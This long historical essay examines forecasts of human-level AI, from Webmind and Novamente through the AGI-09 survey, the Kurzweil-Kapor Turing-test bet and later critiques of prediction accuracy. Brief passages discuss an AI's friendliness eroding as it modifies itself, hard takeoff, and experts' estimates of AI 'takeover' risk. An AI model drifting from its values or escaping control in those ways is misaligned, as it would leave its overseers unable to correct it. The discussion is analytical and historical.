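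The schedule slipped repeatedly. During 1999 the team thought real intelligence was close, but the agents had become too complex for the code to handle, and programmers in Brazil rewrote the core from scratch. Towards the end of 2000 the team again believed it had almost finished and could start teaching the system. All the modules first ran together early in 2001, but the system had hundreds of interacting settings to tune and ran hundreds of times too slowly to be taught.

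The whole system contained more than 750,000 lines of Java. One of the Brazilian engineers then rewrote its most critical parts in about 5,000 lines of C, a faster language, which cheered Goertzel up considerably. But investors had pulled out as the technology market collapsed, and the company, which had once employed 130 people, closed on 2 April 2001. Goertzel described what was left as a "¾ finished thinking machine".

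If three quarters of the work took three and a half years, the last quarter would take about fourteen months at the same pace, well inside his range of 9 to 24 months. But he could only count the work he knew about. Twice before, he had thought the machine was nearly complete and then discovered a large job he had not counted. He admitted that he had started without experience of large-scale software engineering, but he denied that the team could have gone much faster, arguing that creative research always runs into dead ends. He wished he had raised five years of funding at the start.

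Webmind is the most informative episode in Goertzel's record as a forecaster, because for about three years he did have money and staff. The project ended for lack of money, but that doesn't explain why the machine was late.

### A field in which few were trying

Builders had an answer to anyone who pointed at fifty years of failed AI. They said that hardly anybody had attempted general intelligence. Goertzel's *Webmind* article includes an estimate by Peter Voss, an entrepreneur and AI theorist, of what everyone in the field was doing:

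- 80% did not believe in general intelligence, only in a large collection of specific skills
- of the rest, 80% thought it impossible, either ever or for a very long time
- of those who remained, 80% worked on narrow projects for commercial or academic reasons
- of the few still left, 80% had the wrong conceptual framework

Multiplying the remainders gives 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%. In a field of 10,000 researchers that is 16 people, and Voss added that nearly all of them lacked the resources to carry out their ideas.

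Nobody had measured any of these percentages, and to give the last one, Voss had to assume he knew which framework was right. Even if he was roughly correct, his argument only removes some evidence that AGI is hard. It gives no reason to expect that sixteen well-funded people would succeed within a few years. Moravec's account of thirty years at one MIPS had the same limitation.

According to *About Peter Voss*, Voss founded Adaptive A.I. Inc. in December 2001 to develop a commercially viable general-purpose AI engine. His paper *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002) specified a system that could acquire almost any kind of knowledge by itself and improve its own cognitive ability through self-directed learning. It described the requirements and conceptual design of a prototype but gave no timetable. His expectations evidently changed later, since Danaylov (2014) called his optimism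 "revised" when introducing an interview with him.

### Designing first or experimenting first

After Webmind closed, Goertzel and some of his colleagues began work on a new system, Novamente. In March 2002 he sent a mailing list a draft passage about its goals, *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel 2002), explaining why he doubted that Yudkowsky could settle the matter by design.

Yudkowsky wanted an AI to have a goal system with friendliness at the top before it could rewrite itself. Goertzel thought he could approximate this in Novamente by constantly activating a goal of maximising friendliness and encouraging the system to treat its other goals as parts of that one. He was not confident that this arrangement would last. If the AI made a small mistake while modifying itself and became slightly worse at judging what is friendly, it would use that worse judgement to guide its next modification,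 and so on.

If each modification preserved 99.9% of the original idea of friendliness (an invented figure) and nothing restored the rest, about 37% would remain after 1,000 modifications. If the AI noticed and repaired its mistakes, the loss need not accumulate. By Goertzel's account, Yudkowsky expected an AI clever enough to redesign itself to be nearly free of such errors. Goertzel thought that answering the question required an understanding of how Novamente behaves, and that his team was "very far from having" one. In the May essay he put the chance of failure extremely high, while Yudkowsky put it fairly low, and he said that no existing theory could decide between them.

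They also disagreed about which values should be at the top. Goertzel wanted very abstract values, such as creating new patterns and preserving old ones, because he expected these to survive self-modification better than kindness to one particular species. This choice affects when the work can be done. A programmer can write code that measures how many new patterns a system has found, but the system would have to learn to recognise a happy person from experience, with suitable senses and human teachers, because nobody could write code for that.

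Novamente had no such senses. Goertzel considered them a smaller problem than others and deferred the work on perception "at least for a couple years", until 2004 or later. The training in compassion that he considered critical could not properly begin before then. He warned in the same essay that a system without this perceptual ability might reach superhuman intelligence and still be unable to tell whether a human was happy. Deferring perception was therefore safe only if Novamente remained far below human level in the meantime, as it did.

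Goertzel had one small example of an experiment changing a decision about an AGI's values. He thought an AGI could in theory do without a basic urge to look after itself, because it would see that staying in working order helped it to do good. But his team found that its early prototypes needed the urge, because a program has to avoid using up all the available memory at once even if it has not worked out why running out would be bad for the universe. The lesson might not apply to a more capable machine, and Goertzel suggested that the urge could perhaps be removed later.

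Yudkowsky feared that a safety measure would work on a limited mind and then fail on a stronger one, and no experiment on a weak system can rule this out. Goertzel's answer depends on a succession of systems, each a little stronger than the last, and enough time to study each one. There would be enough time if self-improvement took years, as he guessed in 2001, but not if a takeoff took minutes or hours.

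Goertzel still held the experimental view ten years later. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) judged that nobody could guarantee friendliness and proposed ways to improve the odds. They wanted the early stages of self-improvement to go slowly and involve many people, and the software and the theory of its ethics to advance together. They also recommended building AGI sooner, before better technical infrastructure let people who cared little about ethics build it quickly by brute force.

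Building prototypes early allows any preparation that needs them to happen sooner, but it also makes the dangerous machine arrive sooner. Goertzel and Pitt had no estimate of which effect would be larger.

### Novamente's dates

Once Novamente was looking for investors, Goertzel's forecasts became specific again. *AI Coming to a Computer Near You in 2014!*, a blog post from June 2006, describes the company's project plan. With proper funding, Novamente would have human-level AI in six years, or about 2012. The company aimed to have an autonomous "infant" in a simulated world by 2006 or 2007 and the equivalent of a young child by 2009 at the latest. The latest date in the plan was 2014.

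In a talk published early the next year, Goertzel (2007) said the project had been a spare-time effort since 2001, was perhaps 40% implemented, and had only recently acquired three full-time staff. The AI controlled a humanoid figure in a world built from a video-game engine. A human teacher played fetch with it, or hid an object to see whether it remembered that the object still existed. This was a simple way to give the system some of the experience he had put off in 2002, although it was far from recognising happiness.

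He gave three dates in the talk, for different routes and different amounts of money:

- about 2040 for AGI that imitates the processes of the human brain, because neuroscientists did not yet understand higher thought
- 2020 for powerful AGI built by the methods of computer science, if somebody made a concerted effort to fund it
- five years, or about 2012, for Novamente itself, if it got enough funding and everything went right

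He offered 2020 half-jokingly, saying it came "not quite out of a hat" and had a nice ring to it. He considered the computer-science route riskier than copying the brain, because researchers might not be clever enough to find a design that works. But it could be much faster, since it didn't require waiting for the neuroscientists, whom Bostrom had expected to rely on by 2012.

In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", which implies 2016. The New Atlantis (2009) reported him saying at a conference on the Singularity that only seven years were left. His date had therefore not moved, although the original ten years had assumed that people "really tried". It is also at least 24 years earlier than the range in his 2002 essay. The two forecasts are compatible, because he based the 2002 one on existing trends and the 2006 one on a determined effort.

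Like Yudkowsky, Goertzel made his dates depend on funding without estimating how likely the funding was. Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020) reported that he then expected human-level AGI in five to twenty years, or between 2025 and 2040, and still regarded lack of funding as a main obstacle. The funding condition had become hard to interpret by then, because Google and Microsoft were spending heavily but Goertzel thought they were wasting the money on "intellectual dead ends". He had been short of money for the design he thought was right, and that money could remain scarce however much the industry spent.

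### The survey at AGI-09

In March 2009, Ben Goertzel, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel asked 21 participants at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence in Washington, when they expected human-level AI. They published the highlights in a magazine as *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel 2010) and followed with a journal article, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel 2011).

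Eleven of the 21 were academics, six of them PhD students. Most of the others worked at companies or independent research organisations, and one was a patent attorney. All but four were actively doing AI research. The survey asked when AI would reach each of four milestones:

- passing the Turing test
- solving problems as well as a third-grade schoolchild, who is eight or nine years old
- doing scientific work worthy of a Nobel Prize
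- going beyond the human level to superhuman intelligence

For each milestone, participants gave a best guess and the dates by which they were 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% confident. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives the median dates for passing the Turing test as 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Elhefnawy (2010), in a blog post named after the magazine article *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, counted fifteen people who expected a machine to pass the test by the 2040s. Elhefnawy also noted that a significant share answered "never" to some questions, especially the one about superhuman intelligence. At the other extreme, destinyland, in *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, counted seven who expected Nobel-quality work within twenty years, five of whom expected superhuman intelligence along with it.

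The participants agreed that superhuman intelligence would not come before the other milestones, but they disagreed about the order of the others. Two thought the Turing test was harder than Nobel-quality science, one because a machine would have to hide its mental superiority, the other because it would also have to fake many human quirks. Another participant pointed out that advances in language processing might let a program pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a third-grader. The Turing test was also ambiguous, and the organisers encouraged those who asked about it to think of an hour's conversation, since a chatbot might get through five minutes by trickery. A date for "human-level AI" from this survey is therefore a date for when a machine could hold a convincing conversation.

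The participants then answered again on the assumption that AGI research received $100 billion a year, though some read $1 billion because of a typing error. Their dates changed by only a few years. Several thought so much money would slow the field down, because researchers would turn to administration and fund-raising, and many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people. Goertzel and colleagues considered these answers sincere, since the respondents would have been the first to benefit from the money. That is reasonable, although people who run small projects also have a motive to believe that small projects are enough.

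The result fits poorly with Goertzel's own forecasts. He had predicted AGI in 2012 with funding and much later without it, while his colleagues thought that thousands of times more money than any of them had would hardly matter. They may have been answering about the whole field instead of one favoured design. But their answer is some evidence that he did not miss his dates simply for lack of money.

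Survey respondents also estimated the probability of a bad outcome for humanity if the first AI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the American military or a profit-seeking company. Four put it above 60% in every case. Others gave much lower figures and disagreed about which builder would be most dangerous. Some worried mainly about the AI and others about the people who would control it.

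A sample like this one is clearly biased toward early dates. Suppose a thousand researchers make honest guesses about when AGI will arrive, spread widely around 2080, and those with the earliest guesses decide to work on it because it looks achievable. A survey at their conference will find a median decades before 2080, even if nobody exaggerates. With only 21 people, the median is also a single person's answer, and a few different attendees could have shifted it.

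Other surveys of the period fit this explanation. AI Impacts lists a 2005 survey in which 26 technology experts gave a median of 2085 for an AI that functionally replicates the human brain. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI, where most participants did not specialise in AGI, 41% said that simulating every aspect of human intelligence would take more than fifty years and another 41% said it would never happen. Goertzel and colleagues described their own results as broadly in line with that poll, which overstates the agreement, since at most 18% of its respondents expected success within fifty years. The questions differed, however, and simulating every aspect of intelligence is a much stricter standard than passing a Turing test.

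Because the participants leaned towards optimism, their median of 2040 is stronger evidence against the earliest dates, such as Novamente's 2012 and Goertzel's Singularity in 2016. For deciding when to work on friendliness, though, the 10% date matters more than the median. Half of the participants saw at least a 10% chance of a machine passing the Turing test by 2020, so anyone who allowed ten years for preparation had to start in 2010.

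AI builders continued to forecast early dates for general AI at their conferences. The World Economic Forum (2018) reported a poll that two AI companies, GoodAI and SingularityNET, ran at a conference on human-level AI in Prague in August 2018. Of the respondents, 37% expected human-level AI within ten years, another 28% expected it in about twenty, and only 2% said it would never arrive.

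## Contemporaries who doubted the dates or the urgency

Most respondents at AGI-09 had chosen to work on AI, so they were likely to think general intelligence achievable. Sceptics disagreed with the forecasters about whether AGI was near and whether anybody needed to work on friendliness yet. These are separate questions, because urgency depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when AGI arrives.

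### The exchange in *Wired*

Yudkowsky released *Creating Friendly AI* on 18 April 2001, and *Wired* published an article about it the next day, *Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh 2001). Yudkowsky, then 21, told McCullagh that he wouldn't be surprised if the next sunrise were the last before something turned the Earth and Sun into computing elements. When a researcher once started a program that he hoped would be AI-like, Yudkowsky thought there was a 5% chance that the Singularity was about to happen. That is very high for one program, since with fourteen such chances, at least one success would be slightly more likely than not (the chance that all fourteen fail is 0.95^14, or about 49%). McCullagh pointed out that AI had seemed a decade or less away for forty years.

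McCullagh also asked academics what they thought of the treatise. A well-known researcher, whom he did not name, answered, "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code." Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, said that as a practical matter he was "not concerned at all about AI being friendly or not". He thought the challenges of building anything reasonably intelligent were so enormous that friendliness would be relatively easy to solve.

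Even some people who took the Singularity seriously supported the demand for running code. Leitl sided with the unnamed researcher on a mailing list the same day, as did another member, Adrian Tymes. Many months earlier, Tymes had offered to program part of Yudkowsky's plan, but Yudkowsky had asked him to wait for some notes, and he was still waiting. From his experience building complex systems, Tymes thought that a project never gets finished if its specifications stay in one person's head. He still saw a chance, at most a single-digit percentage, that Yudkowsky's handling of the publicity would determine whether the Singularity came around 2005 to 2010 with Friendly AI or around 2030 or later without it.

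It is fair to ask for running code from an organisation that expects to build a transhuman AI by about 2010, but running code is a poor test of whether friendliness needs work. If a hard takeoff is possible, the code that would convince the critic might also be the code that starts it. The critic could reply, correctly in 2001, that nobody had shown a hard takeoff to be likely.

Halevy's argument is better, but it works only if friendliness is easy, and the only reason he gave for thinking so was that intelligence is hard. We can't infer how hard one problem is from how hard another is. He may have meant that people who understand how to build an intelligent system will also understand how to direct it, which is plausible but needs a separate argument.

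Even if Halevy was right, "relatively easy" work can still take years. If reasonable intelligence was fifty years away in 2001 and friendliness would take ten years, researchers had to start by 2041. His argument therefore supports waiting several decades, provided that somebody can tell when reasonable intelligence is ten years away.

Yudkowsky also thought friendliness was the smaller part of the work, requiring a tenth or less of the programming. He and Halevy disagreed mainly about whether engineers could add it late.

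### Whether early work stays useful

Yudkowsky had an answer for people who thought AI was far off. He told McCullagh that if it took another fifty years, one could say that "we have 50 years to plan in advance about friendly AI". He was right that a distant date does not make the problem disappear, but his answer depends on planning done in 2001 still being useful in 2051, for machines that nobody had designed.

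Some early work on friendliness might go out of date, especially detailed work like the Institute's. Yudkowsky described that work as "pretty near the code level" and thought any fairly advanced AI project could readily implement it. But advice on how to arrange the parts of a goal system is useful only if builders make systems with such parts. The argument that a capable system will resist changes to its goals applies to many kinds of machine.

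If detailed design work lost 5% of its value each year as the field changed (an invented figure), about 70% of the work done in 2001 would still be useful for an AI finished in 2008, but less than 8% for one finished in 2051. Yudkowsky's case therefore depended more on the early dates than he admitted in his reply to the sceptics. If AI was fifty years away, training a few researchers or working on the general arguments might have been better than writing guidelines for programmers.

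The loss can apparently be much faster than 5% a year, since he later called everything he had written by 2002 completely obsolete. The effort may still have been useful, because people often find better ideas by working through worse ones.

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (February 2004), Goertzel argued that the urgency depended on the date. He used "Transcension" for any fundamental change that technology brings about in the nature of life and mind, however slowly it comes. If the Singularity was near, he wrote, people had better start worrying about it fast, but if a Transcension was 10,000 years away, there was "no particular need for us to fuss about it at the moment". He thought a Singularity extremely likely, so he saw reason to worry.

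Hardly anyone would dispute either half of that remark, because no plausible preparation takes 10,000 years. Some serious people did expect AI to be roughly that far off. In a recorded conversation in 2009, Yudkowsky asked Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at MIT, whether it was obvious that people would build a self-improving AI within one to ten decades. Aaronson saw no reason in principle why it couldn't eventually happen, but thought "a few thousand years" a more reasonable timescale. MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, quoted the exchange in a 2013 review of AI forecasting and agreed that someone confident of Aaronson's date could work on other global priorities instead.

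Dates like Halevy's are harder to judge, if he had roughly fifty years in mind. Whether they make work on friendliness urgent depends on how long that work takes and how much of it has to wait for a working system.

### Lanier and the "Great Shame"

Halevy told *Wired* that intelligence was hard to build but didn't explain why faster computers wouldn't solve the problem. Jaron Lanier, the computer scientist who coined the term "virtual reality", had tried to explain this seven months earlier in *One Half a Manifesto*, which the website Edge published in September 2000. He accepted the usual forecast that computer speed at a given price would double about every year and a half, and thought that in about thirty years, or twenty doublings, a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product. But he objected that people don't seem to write software much better as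 computers get much faster, which he called the "Great Shame" of computer science.

His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. Around 1990 the indexing took about an hour. In 2000, on a far faster machine, it had to run overnight. Lanier gave several reasons for results like this:

- The work usually grows faster than the problem. If it grows with the square of the problem's size, a computer a million times faster can handle a problem only a thousand times larger. If it doubles with each added item, the same computer can handle just twenty more items.
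- Parts of a computer improve at different rates, so the slowest one holds up the rest. The capacity of hard disks had grown faster than the speed of the connections to them.
- Software is brittle, in that it "breaks before it bends". Large programs fill up with old code that newer code has to work around.
- Programmers are in a hurry, partly because faster chips keep shortening the time between versions, so few of them make the effort to spare their successors trouble.

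Lanier also doubted that a program could bootstrap itself the way Yudkowsky hoped. In every example he knew, the part of a system that could change quickly couldn't change much. Germs soon adapt to a new drug, but they would need a very long time to evolve into owls. He left open whether bad software was the fault of programmers or lay in the nature of software, and said this was the most important question about the future of mankind if the forecasts of Kurzweil, Drexler and Moravec had any credibility at all.

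In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) invited Lanier to try doing a day's work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He argued that old software responded quickly only because it did so little. In 1985, a $5,000 speech-recognition program recognized 1,000 words and required a pause after each one. By 2001, a $50 program recognized 100,000 words and could handle continuous speech. He estimated that software developers' productivity doubled about every six years, compared with one year for processor price-performance.

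By that estimate, productivity would double 4.7 times between 2001 and 2029, so a programmer would become about 25 times more productive while processors became about 270 million times better value. If human-level AI needed a thousand times more from programmers than they could do in 2001, Kurzweil's own figure would put it around 2061. His date holds only if programmers don't have to write most of the intelligence themselves. He answered that researchers would copy the brain's methods, and that the resulting programs would organise themselves by learning, so they could become more complex without the brittleness of hand-written rules.

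Lanier had exaggerated, as he partly admitted. MIRI's review includes a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution by a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms by a factor of about 43,000. But this was a precisely defined mathematical problem, and Lanier's complaint was mostly about large systems that many people have patched over many years.

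His doubts about hand-written software still seem sound, but they were less accurate as a forecast of AI, because the most capable systems of the 2020s are networks that learned from examples, with comparatively little hand-written code. Kurzweil was closer on that point, although engineers built these networks without first modeling the whole brain.

### The bet on the Turing test

Kurzweil and Kapor turned their disagreement into a bet, the first entry in Long Bets, a public register of wagers run by the Long Now Foundation. *Wired* reported in May 2002 that the register's organisers wanted to hold forecasters accountable, since people tend to remember only the few predictions that come true.

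Kapor (2002), in *Bet 1*, predicted: "By 2029 no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test." The stake is $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if he wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The rules, which Kurzweil (2002) published as *A wager on the Turing test*, set the deadline at the end of 2029 and describe each trial as follows:

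1. A committee runs the test. It consists of Kurzweil and Kapor, or people representing their views, and a third member whom the other two choose.
2. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know.
3. Each judge interviews the computer and each of the foils by text message for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews altogether. The computer and the foils may all invent their life stories.
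4. Each judge decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine. The computer has to fool at least two of the three judges.
5. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank has to be at least as high as that of two of the foils.

The computer must meet both conditions. The ranking condition is harder than it looks, because judges who couldn't tell the computer from a person would rank it at random, and it would then meet the condition in only somewhat more than half of all trials. A test session has at least three trials, but the rules don't state how many the computer has to pass, so the committee may have to decide.

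Kapor thought a computer might score perfectly on an American college entrance test or win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because these rely on retained facts. He thought conversation was different because people have bodies and feelings, and a judge can ask about anything they have experienced. He argued that most of what people know about such experience is tacit, so they never write it down and a machine can't learn it from books. A computer that had read a whole library would be a kind of idiot savant, and a judge would soon notice. Kapor also said that AI enthusiasts had a long history of overoptimism, most recently about the expert systems of the 1980s. He objected that Kurzweil was only assuming that the brain's information processing accounts for the mind.

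Kurzweil relied on his usual case for brain-equivalent chips and programs copied from the brain. The machine would then educate itself by reading. In a separate *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, he called the point about book learning Kapor's most compelling argument. He answered that machines could also learn by dealing with people directly and watching them interact on the web.

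Kurzweil also argued that no set of tricks would get a machine without fully human intelligence through a properly designed test, and that a machine that reached that level would "necessarily soar past it". That is why the bet matters for the other forecasts. But if a machine passes while remaining well below people at other things, Kurzweil will win the bet even though this argument was wrong.

The bet is still open. In 2014, the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, but Kurzweil did not claim victory, according to Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014). *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he found the program lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims.

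Later claims are harder to dismiss. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a computer at the same time. When the researchers told the language model GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a similar experiment in Finnish, where judges trying to identify the machine were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16, and undecided in three. With so few games, the experimenters could have missed a moderate ability among the judges to tell the machine from the person.

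Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could and got the opposite result, with only one participant mistaking the machine for a person. They called claims of success premature, but they apparently tested GPT-4, an older model, which may partly explain the disagreement.

These results count against Kapor's claim that a machine trained on text must give itself away, at least in a short conversation. But the bet gives judges two hours with each partner, rather than five minutes shared between two, and Kapor or his representative will help choose the judges. The 524 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. On a similar question about any long, informed and adversarial Turing test, 174 forecasters gave a median date of April 2029, which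 implies little more than an even chance by the deadline. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile, and the lower probability seems more consistent with the bet's strict rules.

### What experts expected in 1972 and 2005

The earliest useful baseline for judging whether individual critics were unusual is a 1972 poll of experts that the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported the following year. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the participants were 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence, and it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. They estimated when computers would be "exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Roughly equal numbers answered twenty years, fifty years and more than fifty years.

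The median answer from Michie's respondents in 1972 was fifty years, or 2022. This is earlier than Vinge's 2023, Kurzweil's 2029 and Bostrom's 2033, so the forecasters of 2000 were not giving unusually early dates by the standards of 1972, though less time now remained. The third of Michie's respondents who said twenty years had been wrong since 1992, which gave people like Halevy a good reason to be cautious.

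MIRI considered this sample more representative than those of later surveys and noted that the most common answer was "More than 50 years". The people who gave it were right, since no computer had adult human intelligence across the board by 2022. But their answer covers both 2023 and Aaronson's few thousand years, so it shows little skill at predicting when AI will arrive. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism*, which counts 63 respondents, points out that there seem to have been only five options, so anybody who expected AI in 35 years may have rounded up to fifty.

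Michie's respondents were also divided about whether a "takeover" by AI was a negligible or a substantial risk, and a few called it overwhelming. In June 1972, Michie and nine other men from machine intelligence and connected industries met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the threats to humanity from machines about as intelligent as humans. They put off doing anything about these threats until the technology was more capable, because they said 1972 was "too early". The historical article *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* argues that this claim was disingenuous and that the men were partly protecting their funding. Halevy arrived at much the same policy 29 years later.

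William Bainbridge's 2005 survey had 26 participants, all contributors to a series of reports on "converging technologies", which covered nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. According to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*, their median estimate was 2085 for when people would have enough computing power and scientific understanding to build "machines that are functionally equivalent to the human brain". They rated the benefit to humanity at only 5.6 out of 10.

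The median is 56 years after Kurzweil's date for the Turing test, and it marks when people will be able to build such machines, which could be some time before anyone does. The late median is surprising because MIRI thought the sample leaned towards enthusiasts for human-level AI. But most of these people were not AI specialists, and a machine might do nearly every human job without being functionally equivalent to a brain.

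Kurzweil recalled a similar gap in RIA Novosti's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026). After he first named 2029, in 1999, Stanford held a conference of a thousand people to discuss the prediction, he said, and they agreed that it would happen but thought it would take a hundred years. He was speaking more than a quarter of a century later, so he may have rounded the numbers.

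Other groups gave much earlier dates. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* lists a 2007 survey by Bruce Klein in which 888 people gave a median between 2030 and 2050. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* notes that Klein was working with both Novamente and the Singularity Institute at the time. He asked when people might see AI beyond the human level. His respondents were dating a more advanced event than Bainbridge's, yet expected it at least 35 years sooner.

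## How later researchers judged the early forecasts, 2008 to 2022

Surveys taken two years apart had given medians at least 35 years apart, which raised the question of whether anyone could predict when AI would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to answer it in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* by examining past predictions. Stuart Armstrong worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kaj Sotala at the Singularity Institute, so some of the predictions they judged were by colleagues.

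### Ninety-five dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, two researchers at the Singularity Institute, had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Only 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year by the following rules:

- for a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down
- for a year with a stated likelihood of 50%, he took that year
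- for a collection of expert opinions, he took the median expert's date
- if somebody dated only a partial AI or a superintelligence, he took that date unchanged

Under the first rule, Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 would become 2017. The Singularity Institute's range of 2005 to 2020 would become 2012, although Yudkowsky thought 2008 or 2010 more likely. The last rule combines dates for superintelligence with dates for human-level AI, which the forecasters treated as separate events. Armstrong thought this did little harm, because few predictions on the list were about AI below or above human level, and the two kinds were about equally common. He also had to make judgement calls, such as whether "within thirty years" meant a range with its midpoint fifteen years away or an end date thirty years away.

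The predicted dates for human-level AI often differed by fifty years, and seven of them, including three by experts, fell after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala took this spread as strong evidence that experts were not predicting well. Since human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once, a spread this wide does mean that most of the dates must be badly wrong.

Psychological research on expertise had led the researchers to expect this. People tend to develop good judgement on tasks that repeat, can be broken into parts, and give quick feedback. No AI forecaster had seen human-level AI arrive, so none had received such feedback.

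Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished between insight and "grind", which takes only hard work and money. People are often good at estimating how long grind will take, provided they are not directly involved in the project. Insight is much harder to predict, and mathematicians seldom try to say when somebody will solve a famous problem. Forecasts based on computer speed treat AI as grind, which is legitimate only if the forecaster has shown that no new insight is needed. Armstrong and Sotala put Bostrom's 1998 paper in this class, which is slightly unfair because he had at least allowed fifteen years for neuroscience. Yudkowsky and Goertzel were both estimating when they would finish their own projects, so the caveat about direct involvement applies to them.

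Armstrong and Sotala also used the data to test two popular theories about why people choose the dates they do. Under one, the Maes-Garreau law, forecasters put AI near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and they rejected the theory because only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of it.

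The other theory is that forecasters always predict AI in fifteen to twenty-five years, which is soon enough to make their work seem important but too far off for them to be proved wrong during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for this. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) lay 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The two groups looked almost identical, and so did the 15 predictions that had already failed, most of which were made before the field's slump in the 1980s and 1990s. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing in predicting dates, and that recent predictions might well suffer from the same errors as the failed ones.

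The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks. A prediction made in 1965 for 2065 could not have failed by 2012, so the failed group leaves out nearly all the long forecasts. A correct prediction and a wrong one can also look equally far ahead. If human-level AI arrived in 2030, a prediction of "twenty years" would have been fifty years off if made in 1960 and exactly right if made in 2010.

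### The misread column

The claim that experts do no better than anybody else stood for four years, until Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced the mistake to the "expert authority" column, one of several that recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction. It had 62 entries, exactly the number of supposed experts.

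That label apparently meant either that an expert had used his own intuition without giving reasons or that a non-expert had relied on experts. An expert who did give reasons therefore counted as a non-expert. Moravec, Kurzweil and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups. Goertzel, who had spent years building AI, was among the non-experts, while Bostrom, a philosopher, was among the experts.

Grace thought only about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group, though another thirty were doubtful for other reasons. So the label was related to expertise, but too loosely for the result to mean much. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had published their data. He argued that their broader conclusion still held because experts disagreed widely, many past predictions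 had failed, and the psychological research gave reason to expect poor judgement.

He was right about individual forecasters, but as Grace had observed, a set of forecasts can still be informative when they disagree widely. If a hundred people guess the weight of an ox and their guesses span half a tonne, most of them are wrong, yet the middle guess may be quite good. It is useful only if the errors fall on both sides of the true value, so the next step was to check whether they leaned one way.

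AI Impacts cut the 95 entries to 65 for its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, mainly by removing duplicates, survey results, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and statements that were not about general AI. It also replaced Armstrong's single year for each prediction with two, the earliest year in which the person implied that AI was more likely than not and the latest year in which they implied that it was less likely than not. Armstrong's rules could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although people probably mean much the same thing by both. The medians for the two years were 2037 and 2033, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's reading, so his choices had not distorted the middle of the distribution much.

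AI Impacts sorted the forecasters into four groups, and their predictions differed. The medians in the table are for predictions made since 2000. The percentages come from an analysis that Armstrong sent to Grace to replace the faulty one.

| Group | Median year for AI | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
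| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |
| All | 2042 | 36% | 22% |

The numbers are very small, and the 54% figure represents seven of the 13 AGI researchers. Armstrong still saw a tendency to favour dates 10 to 25 years away in every group except the last. The cleaned data supported the Maes-Garreau law no better than the original data had. Under the law, older people should predict clearly shorter waits, but the correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero.

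### Who publishes a date

The table suggests that the errors are probably mostly in one direction. AI Impacts considered two possible reasons for this, based on who enters the field and who speaks up.

People who are optimistic about general AI are more likely to work on it, as the AGI-09 survey illustrated. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* compares groups of forecasters to estimate how much this might bias predictions. Futurists gave the earliest dates, slightly earlier than AGI researchers did. AGI researchers' dates were about two decades earlier than those of other AI researchers, whose dates were several decades earlier than those of the people classed as "others". If selection explains these gaps, most of the error should be in the forecasts of the smaller, self-selected group. Since 29 of the 41 public predictions made since 2000 came from AI or AGI researchers,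 the collection as a whole would then be too early, by something like decades.

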